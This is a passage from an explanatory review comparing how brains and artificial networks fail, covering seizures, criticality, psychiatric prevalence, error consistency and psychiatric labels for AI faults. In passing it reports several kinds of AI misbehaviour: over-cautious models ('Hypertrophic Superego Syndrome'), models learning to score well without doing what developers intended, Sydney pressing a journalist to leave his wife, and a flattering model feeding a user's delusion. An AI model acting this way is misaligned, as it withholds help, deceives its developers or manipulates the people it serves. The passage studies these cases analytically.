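These forms do not depend on a large brain. Mathematicians first worked them out for bursts of activity in a single neuron, and Jirsa and colleagues' model has only five variables. However, each variable stands for the combined activity of many cells, so the model does not show that five neurons could have a seizure. Similar forms also do not imply the same biological cause, and according to *Degeneracy in epilepsy*, many different faults can probably produce them.

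#### Every brain can seize, but few have epilepsy

A strong enough electric shock can make any healthy brain seize, as Bernard, Jirsa and colleagues (2014) point out in *On seizure dynamics and propagation*. Psychiatrists induce seizures this way in anaesthetised patients to treat severe depression. *The critical dynamics of hippocampal seizures* reports that researchers induced seizures in healthy mice the first time they stimulated a circuit in the hippocampus. Conversely, surgically removed epileptic tissue needs some disturbance before it produces seizure activity, according to *Neuronal network models of epileptogenesis*. Healthy and epileptic brains therefore seem to differ in how easily they seize rather than in whether they can.

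This supports the claim that every brain will have a seizure given some input, but it is weak evidence of how often seizures happen in ordinary life. The World Health Organization estimates in *Epilepsy* (2024) that up to 10% of people have a seizure at some point, but that only 4 to 10 in every 1,000 have active epilepsy. Up to 70% of people with epilepsy could live without seizures with suitable medicine, and about a quarter of cases are preventable, for example by avoiding head injuries and infections.

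Brains also have ways to stop a seizure. *Spreading depression as an innate antiseizure mechanism* describes animal experiments in which seizures set off a slow wave that silenced neurons and suppressed further seizures for more than 30 minutes. The study proposes that this wave is an emergency defense against seizures. People experience the wave as a migraine aura, so the protection has a side effect.

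### Is the healthy brain close to the edge?

Many neuroscientists think that the healthy cortex stays near criticality, the point between activity that dies out and activity that keeps spreading. Suppose each active neuron triggers m others on average. Activity fades if m is below 1 and grows if m is above 1. Below 1, a single spike (one neuron's electrical pulse) leads to an average of

1/(1 − m)

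spikes in total, including itself. That is 2 spikes if m is 0.5, 10 if m is 0.9 and 50 if m is 0.98.

A neuron with 10,000 outgoing connections has an m of 1 if each connection has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering its target. With 20,000 connections, m stays at 1 if that chance halves. As with the stability condition for random networks, adding connections is dangerous only if the connections do not weaken to compensate.

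In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex and called them neuronal avalanches. On average, each active site was followed by about one other. Avalanches ten times as large were about 32 times as rare, as theory predicts at criticality. When the researchers blocked inhibition, very large avalanches became too common. In 2009 Woodrow Shew and colleagues found that similar tissue could distinguish the widest range of stimulus strengths when its balance of excitation and inhibition produced critical avalanches. A brain near criticality may therefore be both more sensitive and closer to runaway activity.

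The evidence for criticality is disputed, partly because Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed that random processes with no critical point can produce the same pattern of avalanche sizes. Electrodes also record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a region. In 2018 Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann used a method that corrects for this and estimated that m was about 0.98 in rats, cats and monkeys, slightly below the critical value. In 2025 Keith Hengen and Shew analysed 140 datasets and argued that much of the disagreement came from a choice of method, and that the evidence favours criticality.

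If m is 0.98, a 2% increase in the average effect of a spike would take the cortex to the critical point. A brain with an m of 0.5 would have a much larger safety margin, but signals would fade before they travelled far. The same trade-off applies to random networks near May's threshold.

It is less clear that seizures begin when the cortex drifts past the critical point. Many systems recover from small disturbances more slowly as they approach a tipping point, but Papo and Buldú cite a study suggesting that seizures may occur without this slowing.

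### Cutting connections

Surgery tests causes better than scans do, because surgeons change the network and can then see whether the seizures change. In a corpus callosotomy, they cut some or all of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The operation is for patients whose seizures persist despite medicine and either start in several places or spread quickly from one half to the other.

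*Long-term follow-up seizure outcomes after corpus callosotomy* (Wu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 studies that followed patients for at least a year. Only about 12% of patients became free of all seizures, but about 62% became free of drop attacks, in which a person suddenly falls. Cutting the whole corpus callosum stopped drop attacks more often than cutting only the front part.

| Operation | Free of all seizures | Free of drop attacks |
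|---|---|---|
| Front part cut | 6.8% | 57.1% |
| Complete cut | 11.4% | 71.5% |

The difference in freedom from all seizures could be due to chance. *Beyond seizures* describes a later group of 24 patients, of whom 3 became seizure-free and another 18 had fewer seizures.

These results suggest that connections between the two halves of the brain help seizures spread, but that most patients' seizures can start without them. They do not show that fewer connections are better for the brain as a whole. About 12% of patients had acute disconnection syndrome, in which the halves suddenly fail to coordinate and a patient may stop speaking. These patients recovered almost completely within a few months. The evidence is of low to moderate quality because most of the studies were small and had no comparison group.

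Removing the area where seizures start has stronger support. In 2001 Samuel Wiebe and colleagues randomly assigned 80 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy to surgery or continued medicine. After a year, 58% of the surgery group were free of seizures that impaired awareness, compared with 8% of the medicine group. These results are not directly comparable with those for callosotomy, because these patients had a single source of seizures that surgeons could remove. The trial does show that a local fault can sustain epilepsy, since the surgery left almost all of the brain's other connections intact.

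### Too few connections, or the wrong ones

In other conditions, the problem may be a lack of connections. In *From synapse to system*, Gupta, Jha and colleagues (2026) describe a strong genetic link between schizophrenia and C4A, a gene that helps the brain remove synapses. Too much pruning could thin the cortex and weaken communication between regions. That would fit Hoffman and McGlashan's simulation, in which false words appeared only after most connections were gone. However, it is hard to establish when the excess pruning happens in people. *Prefrontal connectomics* adds that regions at the front of the brain act less like hubs in people with schizophrenia.

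Autism may involve too little synaptic pruning. In 2014, Guomei Tang and colleagues examined brain tissue from young people who had died and counted the spines, where many synapses form, on one type of neuron in one part of the cortex. Between childhood and late adolescence, spine density fell by about 45% in people without autism but only about 16% in those with it. Scans of autistic people have shown both stronger and weaker connections between brain regions than usual, so extra synapses do not necessarily produce a more connected brain.

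Gupta and colleagues find signs of an imbalance between excitation and inhibition in both conditions. A brain can have this imbalance with too many synapses, too few, or a normal number that are too strong or too weak. Connection density is therefore a poor guide to which brains develop a disorder.

### What the number of patients implies

The WHO's *Mental health* (2025) estimates that more than a billion people have a mental health condition. The table also uses figures from the WHO fact sheets *Schizophrenia* (2025) and *Autism* (2025), and from a report on WHO estimates by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, *Over 1 billion people were affected by mental health conditions in 2021*.

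| Condition | People affected | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Any mental health condition | About 1 in 7 | 14% |
| Autism | About 1 in 127 | 0.8% |
| Bipolar disorder | About 1 in 150 adults | 0.7% of adults |
| Active epilepsy | 4 to 10 in 1,000 | 0.4 to 1% |
| Schizophrenia | About 1 in 345 | 0.3% |

Everyone has a large, densely connected brain, but more than 99% of people do not have schizophrenia, so such a brain is not enough to cause it. It might still be necessary, but something else, such as genes, injury or experience, must determine who develops the disorder.

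The figures in the table cover people who have a condition now or had one recently, but many more people have one at some time in their lives. In 2023 John McGrath and colleagues analysed surveys of more than 150,000 people in 29 countries and estimated that about half of the population develops a mental disorder by the age of 75. Avshalom Caspi and colleagues followed about 1,000 New Zealanders from birth, interviewed them repeatedly, and found that 86% had met the criteria for at least one disorder by the age of 45. These findings give some support to a weaker claim, that most human brains go wrong in some way at some time. But the 86% figure includes mild and temporary problems, and it combines disorders that may have little in common.

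Although not everyone develops a brain disorder, some minimum share of any population might always do so. Today's rates cannot establish such a minimum, and they vary too much for brain size to explain them. According to the WHO, about 49 in every 100,000 people are diagnosed with epilepsy each year in rich countries, but the rate can reach 139 in poorer ones, probably because of infections, injuries and less access to care.

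*Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (Anieto and GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) estimates that the age-adjusted share of people with a mental disorder rose by about 24% from 1990 to 2023. Better surveys and changes in diagnosis may account for part of the rise, but human brains cannot have grown enough in one generation to explain it.

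## Whether the arguments carry over between brains and artificial networks

The clinical evidence concerns brains, and most of the proofs and experiments concern artificial networks. The claim that *any* large, densely connected learner must fail needs arguments that apply to both. Using the same word for both does not show that an argument about one applies to the other. For example, people and metal can both be described as having "fatigue", but rest does not repair cracked metal.

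### Three conditions for a valid transfer

An argument about failure carries over from one kind of system to the other if

- its premises are true of both;
- the same kind of scale causes the failure in both;
- the failures are the same kind of thing, so that evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

The table applies these conditions to the main arguments.

| Argument | Premises true of both? | Same kind of scale? | Same kind of failure? |
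|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | Partly. Brains are full of loops, but many artificial networks only pass signals forwards | Partly. Inputs per unit matter in both, but the number of layers matters mainly in artificial networks | No. Runaway activity in brains, failed training in artificial networks |
| Memory overload | Partly. Both store many memories in the same connections, but not by Hopfield's simple rule | Yes. Memories relative to capacity | Partly. Both can lose or blend memories |
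| Facts seen once | Partly. Both have gaps in their knowledge, but only base models learn to match the frequencies in text | Yes. The share of facts seen once, not the size of the system | Partly. Both can fill a gap with a falsehood |
| High-dimensional inputs | Unknown. Natural images may be too tightly clustered for the proofs to apply | Yes. Input dimension | Partly. The known effects are much weaker in people |
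| Failure of one part | No. Neither system usually fails when one unit does | Yes. Number of parts | No. The failure of a single unit is rarely noticeable in either |
| Normal accidents | Possibly. Nobody has measured coupling in both | Neither depends directly on size | Partly. Small faults can combine and spread in both |

No argument fully meets all three conditions. The memory overload argument comes closest because any memory of fixed size has a limit, but that limit does not imply that larger systems fail more often.

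It is harder to judge whether the argument about instability carries over. A language model has no loops while it works out its next word, but it then adds that word to its input, creating a loop through which early mistakes can lead to later ones. May's condition does not describe this loop, because it concerns small disturbances around a resting state and a growing text has no resting state. The remedy carries over better than the failure does. Making connection strengths proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of inputs per unit, helps to stabilise both kinds of network. The failures differ in that developers can return to a saved version of a model when its error jumps suddenly during training, whereas a brain that has a seizure has to keep working.

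The argument about facts seen once carries over only in part. A person and a base model can both lack a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, but the training goal leads the base model to guess a date when asked. A person can usually tell that they never learned the date, and has no similar reason to name one.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents concerns how parts interact and how much slack they have, whatever they are made of, so it could in principle cover a brain. But it is hard to apply to brains because they seem to have both tight coupling and slack. A seizure can spread along ordinary connections, yet neurons can fall silent and recover, and signals often have other routes. The theory carries over more easily to groups of AI agents, which exchange messages and share tools much as the departments of a company do.

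### Differences that affect whether a failure is avoidable

Brains have wiring limits that artificial networks mostly don't have. A large brain may depend on a few long nerve fibres, which makes each one a weak point. In an artificial network, a connection is a stored number. Adding connections takes more memory and computation, but a connection between distant units isn't necessarily more fragile than any other.

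A brain also has to work while it grows and ages. An artificial network's weights do not decay with time, although its knowledge becomes outdated as the world changes. Theories that link schizophrenia to synaptic pruning, or dementia to long life, therefore have no direct counterpart in a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

Natural selection favours genes that leave more descendants, even if some carriers suffer. Developers choose what to reward and can change it in the next version, so they do not have to accept the trade-offs that evolution produced. However, they can only reward what they can measure, and a model may learn to score well without doing what they intended. Both natural selection and training can therefore favour something other than reliability, but developers can correct training much faster than species evolve.

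The greatest practical difference is that developers can copy a network. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that researchers can compare a machine with an identical copy that lacked some experience to establish whether the experience caused a change. Psychiatrists cannot do this with a patient. Developers can also restore an earlier version, retrain the network or average several answers. But if a million people use copies of one model, they are all exposed to the same weaknesses, whereas one person's illness does not alter other people's brains.

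### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

Sinapayen proposes comparing systems by where they fail, which offers a way to test whether their failures are alike. Sinapayen suggests looking for "failure points", where performance suddenly drops to zero, because they are easier to find than a gradual decline. Researchers also have to check that a supposed failure is real. One photograph of three people in a golf cart had the official label "kid", so a person who answered "people" would have been marked wrong.

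Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a measure called error consistency to compare people with image-recognition networks. Suppose a person and a network each label 80% of a set of images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so their results would match on 68%. Error consistency measures how far the real figure exceeds this:

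κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match).

If their results match on 84% of the images, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.5. κ is 1 if they make errors on exactly the same images and 0 if the overlap is no greater than chance. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain that two equally accurate observers would be expected to have a κ of 0.5 if one copied half of the other's answers and answered the rest independently.

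In one experiment, people saw pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories for it.

| Pair | Average error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard later network | 0.068 |
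| A person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has loops, as the visual system does, but its errors were much closer to those of an ordinary feedforward network than to those of people. The gap between networks and people varied with the kind of picture, and on silhouettes, more accurate networks made more human-like errors. The high agreement between networks limits the benefit of averaging them, since averaging works best when errors are independent.

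*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that networks trained on much larger datasets narrowed the gap, but that it remained large on 12 sets of images. The networks were more accurate than people on those sets, which can make them look less human than they are. If people get 75% of images right and a network gets 95% right, κ cannot exceed about 0.27, even if the network fails only on images that people also find hard.

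Klein and colleagues reanalysed comparisons between people and 52 networks. The finding that people resemble one another more than networks resemble people held up, but many differences between networks could have been due to chance. Rankings of which network is most human-like are therefore less reliable than that finding.

Newer networks have mostly become more accurate without making the same errors as people. In *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), 19 people made 11,400 judgements about pictures with unfamiliar distortions, such as a photograph rebuilt from small tiles of other pictures. The best networks matched or beat the best person, but error consistency between networks and people ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks use different strategies from people, although differences in accuracy may explain part of the mismatch in errors.

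In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by grouping distorted pictures according to how hard people found them and excluding those nobody could recognise. People's answers still matched one another's more closely than any network's answers matched theirs. But on moderately distorted pictures, several networks' wrong labels resembled people's almost as closely as people's resembled one another's, apparently because some features mislead both people and networks. Models trained on pictures and text together were the most consistently human-like, while older convolutional networks, which detect local patterns such as edges and textures, did well on mild distortions and badly on severe ones.

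Shared errors do not prove that two systems work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare such systems to sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same list. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 images of skin that every model misclassified, whereas chance would produce between 0 and 3. Ambiguous images could explain these shared errors, but so could similar designs or training data.

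Recordings from monkeys suggest that artificial networks can become worse models of the brain as they become more accurate. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared hundreds of networks with neurons in a part of the monkey brain that helps recognise objects. The networks' predictions of the neurons' responses improved with accuracy up to about 70% on a standard test, then tended to get worse. The most accurate networks often relied on features that people consider unimportant, such as backgrounds and watermarks. In object recognition, at least, making artificial networks larger or more accurate does not make them a reliable guide to how brains fail.

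### Wallace's argument for minds of every kind

Rodrick Wallace of the New York State Psychiatric Institute makes a more general argument for carrying results over from one system to another, which does not require the two to make the same errors. *Collective consciousness and its pathologies* (Wallace, Fullilove and colleagues, 2007) defines cognition as comparing a signal with a learned or inherited picture of the world and choosing one response from many. By this definition, a brain, a hospital or a team of people with computers can be cognitive.

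The next step is to count the sequences of signals and internal states that lead to a response. Let N(n) be the number of likely sequences of length n. If the limit

H = lim log N(n)/n

exists as n grows and is the same for every sequence, Wallace and colleagues treat the process as an information source, like a stream of messages. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 bit if each extra step doubles the number of sequences. The theorems of information theory then apply to the source, whatever carries out the process.

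The Rate Distortion Theorem sets the minimum amount of information needed to represent something with a given level of error. Transmitting a fair coin toss perfectly takes one bit, but about 0.53 bits are enough if one toss in ten may be wrong. A system with limited capacity must therefore lose detail somewhere. Wallace and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which about half the people counting passes in a basketball video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk across the court. An organisation can reduce this blindness by attending to several things at once, but its departments may then distort one another's messages, or the whole organisation may become locked into a harmful routine.

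*A Global Workspace perspective on mental disorders* applies the same theorem to systems in which one shared channel broadcasts information to many specialised processes. It treats some mental disorders as failures of emotional, social and cultural contexts to keep conscious thought within bounds. *On the Inherent Instability of Biocognition* (Wallace, Leonova and Gochhait, 2022) extends Wallace's claim of inherent instability to almost all biological cognition, and compares it to blood pressure.

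The argument could apply to both brains and machines, but only where its premises hold. The 2007 paper restricts the theory to cognitive processes that have a suitable limit H, and acknowledges that some probably don't. Whether a particular language model has such a limit is an empirical question. A limit on capacity also does not determine how often a system fails, or whether its failures resemble an illness. Because more capacity allows less distortion, the argument does not show that failures grow with size. At most, it supports a trade-off between accuracy and the resources needed for capacity and control.

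### Psychiatric names for AI failures

Other researchers apply psychiatric terms to AI without relying on a theorem. Behzadan and colleagues adopted the American Psychiatric Association's definition of a mental disorder as a pattern associated with distress, disability, increased risk of death or a significant loss of autonomy. An AI system can lose the ability to pursue its objectives, but nobody knows whether it can feel distress.

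*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) lists 32 AI dysfunctions in the style of a psychiatric manual. A model with "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" gets stuck in useless loops of reasoning, and one with "Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome" is too cautious to be helpful. The paper calls the framework "analogical, not literal" and presents it as a shared vocabulary for finding and treating faults.

To test the vocabulary, 12 people chose one of three diagnoses for each of 20 real incidents. On average, 83.8% chose the most popular diagnosis, compared with about 48% expected from random guessing, so people can use the labels fairly consistently. But consistent labeling does not imply a common cause. Two of the faults did not come from a network's learning. One, in ordinary software, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and the other, in a 2012 trading program, lost $440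 million in 45 minutes.

*Psychopathia Machinalis* also claims that these dysfunctions become more complex as AI systems gain autonomy. A collection of incidents cannot establish this trend without a count of how often systems at each level of autonomy work properly.

*M-CARE* (2026) describes 20 cases in a format based on medical case reports. One, "Persistent Delusion Under Feedback", concerns a model that ignores signals that contradict it. Like *Psychopathia Machinalis*, *M-CARE* does not claim that the model has a delusion in the psychiatric sense. Such names can help engineers recognise a pattern, but they are not evidence that a treatment for people would work on a machine.

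### Hallucination, confabulation and psychosis

Hallucination is a good test of whether brains and artificial networks share more than terminology. *Hallucinations both in and out of context* describes simulations based on the theory that the brain combines expectations with evidence from the senses, giving more weight to whichever it treats as more precise. In these simulations, unrealistic expectations may cause hallucinations only once the system gives less weight to its senses. A person might then hear a voice they expect when there is no sound.

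*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* draws a parallel with Whisper, a program that turns speech into text. When the sound is unclear, the patterns Whisper learned in training can dominate, and it may write words that nobody said. Here the likeness is more than verbal, since in both systems expectation can override an incoming signal. But the article notes that Whisper does not perform the calculations that the theory attributes to the brain.

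A chatbot that invents a birthday is a weaker case, because it is not misperceiving a signal. "Confabulation" is a better description, which in neurology means filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intending to deceive. *Psychopathia Machinalis* classes AI hallucination as "Synthetic Confabulation". But this term is also misleading about the cause. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* cites a theory that people confabulate when one half of the brain fails to monitor the other, whereas a base model can invent a birthday without any damage, because it learned to predict text.

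"AI psychosis" usually refers to symptoms in people who use AI, not to a state of the machine. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) defines it as psychological or psychiatric symptoms that begin or worsen after intense or prolonged interaction with AI. A model that flatters a user may contribute to the user's delusion without having one itself. Cases of AI psychosis are therefore evidence about how AI products affect their users, and do not show that large artificial networks become psychotic.

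A machine's own words are also poor evidence of a disorder. In 2025 Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read stories of accidents and military ambushes, and fell part of the way back after relaxation exercises. Schulz and Scheuber then asked models from three other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. The predictions matched the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4's scores could therefore reflect an anxiety-like state, or just its knowledge of how people answer such questionnaires.

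Schulz and Scheuber propose that a study of disorder in a machine should show that the machine's history caused the disorder, that only a process shared with people explains it, and that it fits one theory of the human disorder better than rival theories. None of the 43 studies they examined met all three criteria, and the three studies that tested rival theories were inconclusive.

These criteria are hard to meet, but not impossible. In the 1960s researchers found that dogs that had been unable to stop electric shocks often failed to escape later shocks they could have stopped. In an experiment with a similar design, Schulz and Scheuber trained 16 pairs of identical small language models. Both models in each pair took the same actions and earned the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on what it did. In every pair, that model later learned a new task faster than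 the other. Schulz and Scheuber still count the result as untested, because they did not check whether a model that had only read about this history would behave the same way.

*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* looks for similarities between people and language models in what causes symptoms. It adapts a theory in which a disorder consists of symptoms that keep one another going. In a person, worry can cause sleeplessness, which causes more worry. A similar loop inside a model would be a closer match to a human disorder than a similar questionnaire score, but researchers would still need to show that the loop works the same way in both.

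### Brains as a guide to safer AI

Some neuroscientists draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison. If brains are large, flexible and mostly dependable, they may show how to build AI systems that are too. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay based on a longer paper, identifies three areas where brains could help:

- **Robustness.** People usually recognise photographs with small changes that fool networks. If researchers understood why, they might be able to give networks the same resistance.
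- **Specification.** People can often infer what someone means from an ambiguous instruction. Studying how brains do this might help AI systems follow the intention behind a request.
- **Verification.** Neuroscientists have spent decades studying networks that nobody designed, and their methods could help engineers check how an artificial one works.

Experiments give the first idea some support. Linsley and colleagues used a game to map which parts of a picture people consider important for recognising it, then trained networks to rely on similar parts. The networks' responses to adversarial attacks became more like people's, and they predicted the activity of monkey neurons better.

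However, copying the brain's structure may not be enough, as CORnet-S illustrates. The leading networks in *LAION-C* also handled some unfamiliar distortions better than people, so people are not always the best model of robustness. Linsley and colleagues argue that larger datasets and better test scores will not by themselves make networks more brain-like, so developers who want human-like vision have to train for it deliberately.

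The Transmitter essay itself warns that not all human traits are safe. It cites Sydney, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that told a journalist in 2023 that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Sydney had learned from human writing, perhaps including hostile exchanges on social media. The essay therefore proposes copying only useful abilities, but acknowledges that neuroscientists do not yet understand many of them, such as balancing competing rewards.

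Human safety also depends on things outside the brain. Other people can notice when someone behaves dangerously, and one person can do only a limited amount in a day. An AI system with a human-like mind and a sensible person's judgement could run as thousands of copies at once, so it would still need other safeguards.
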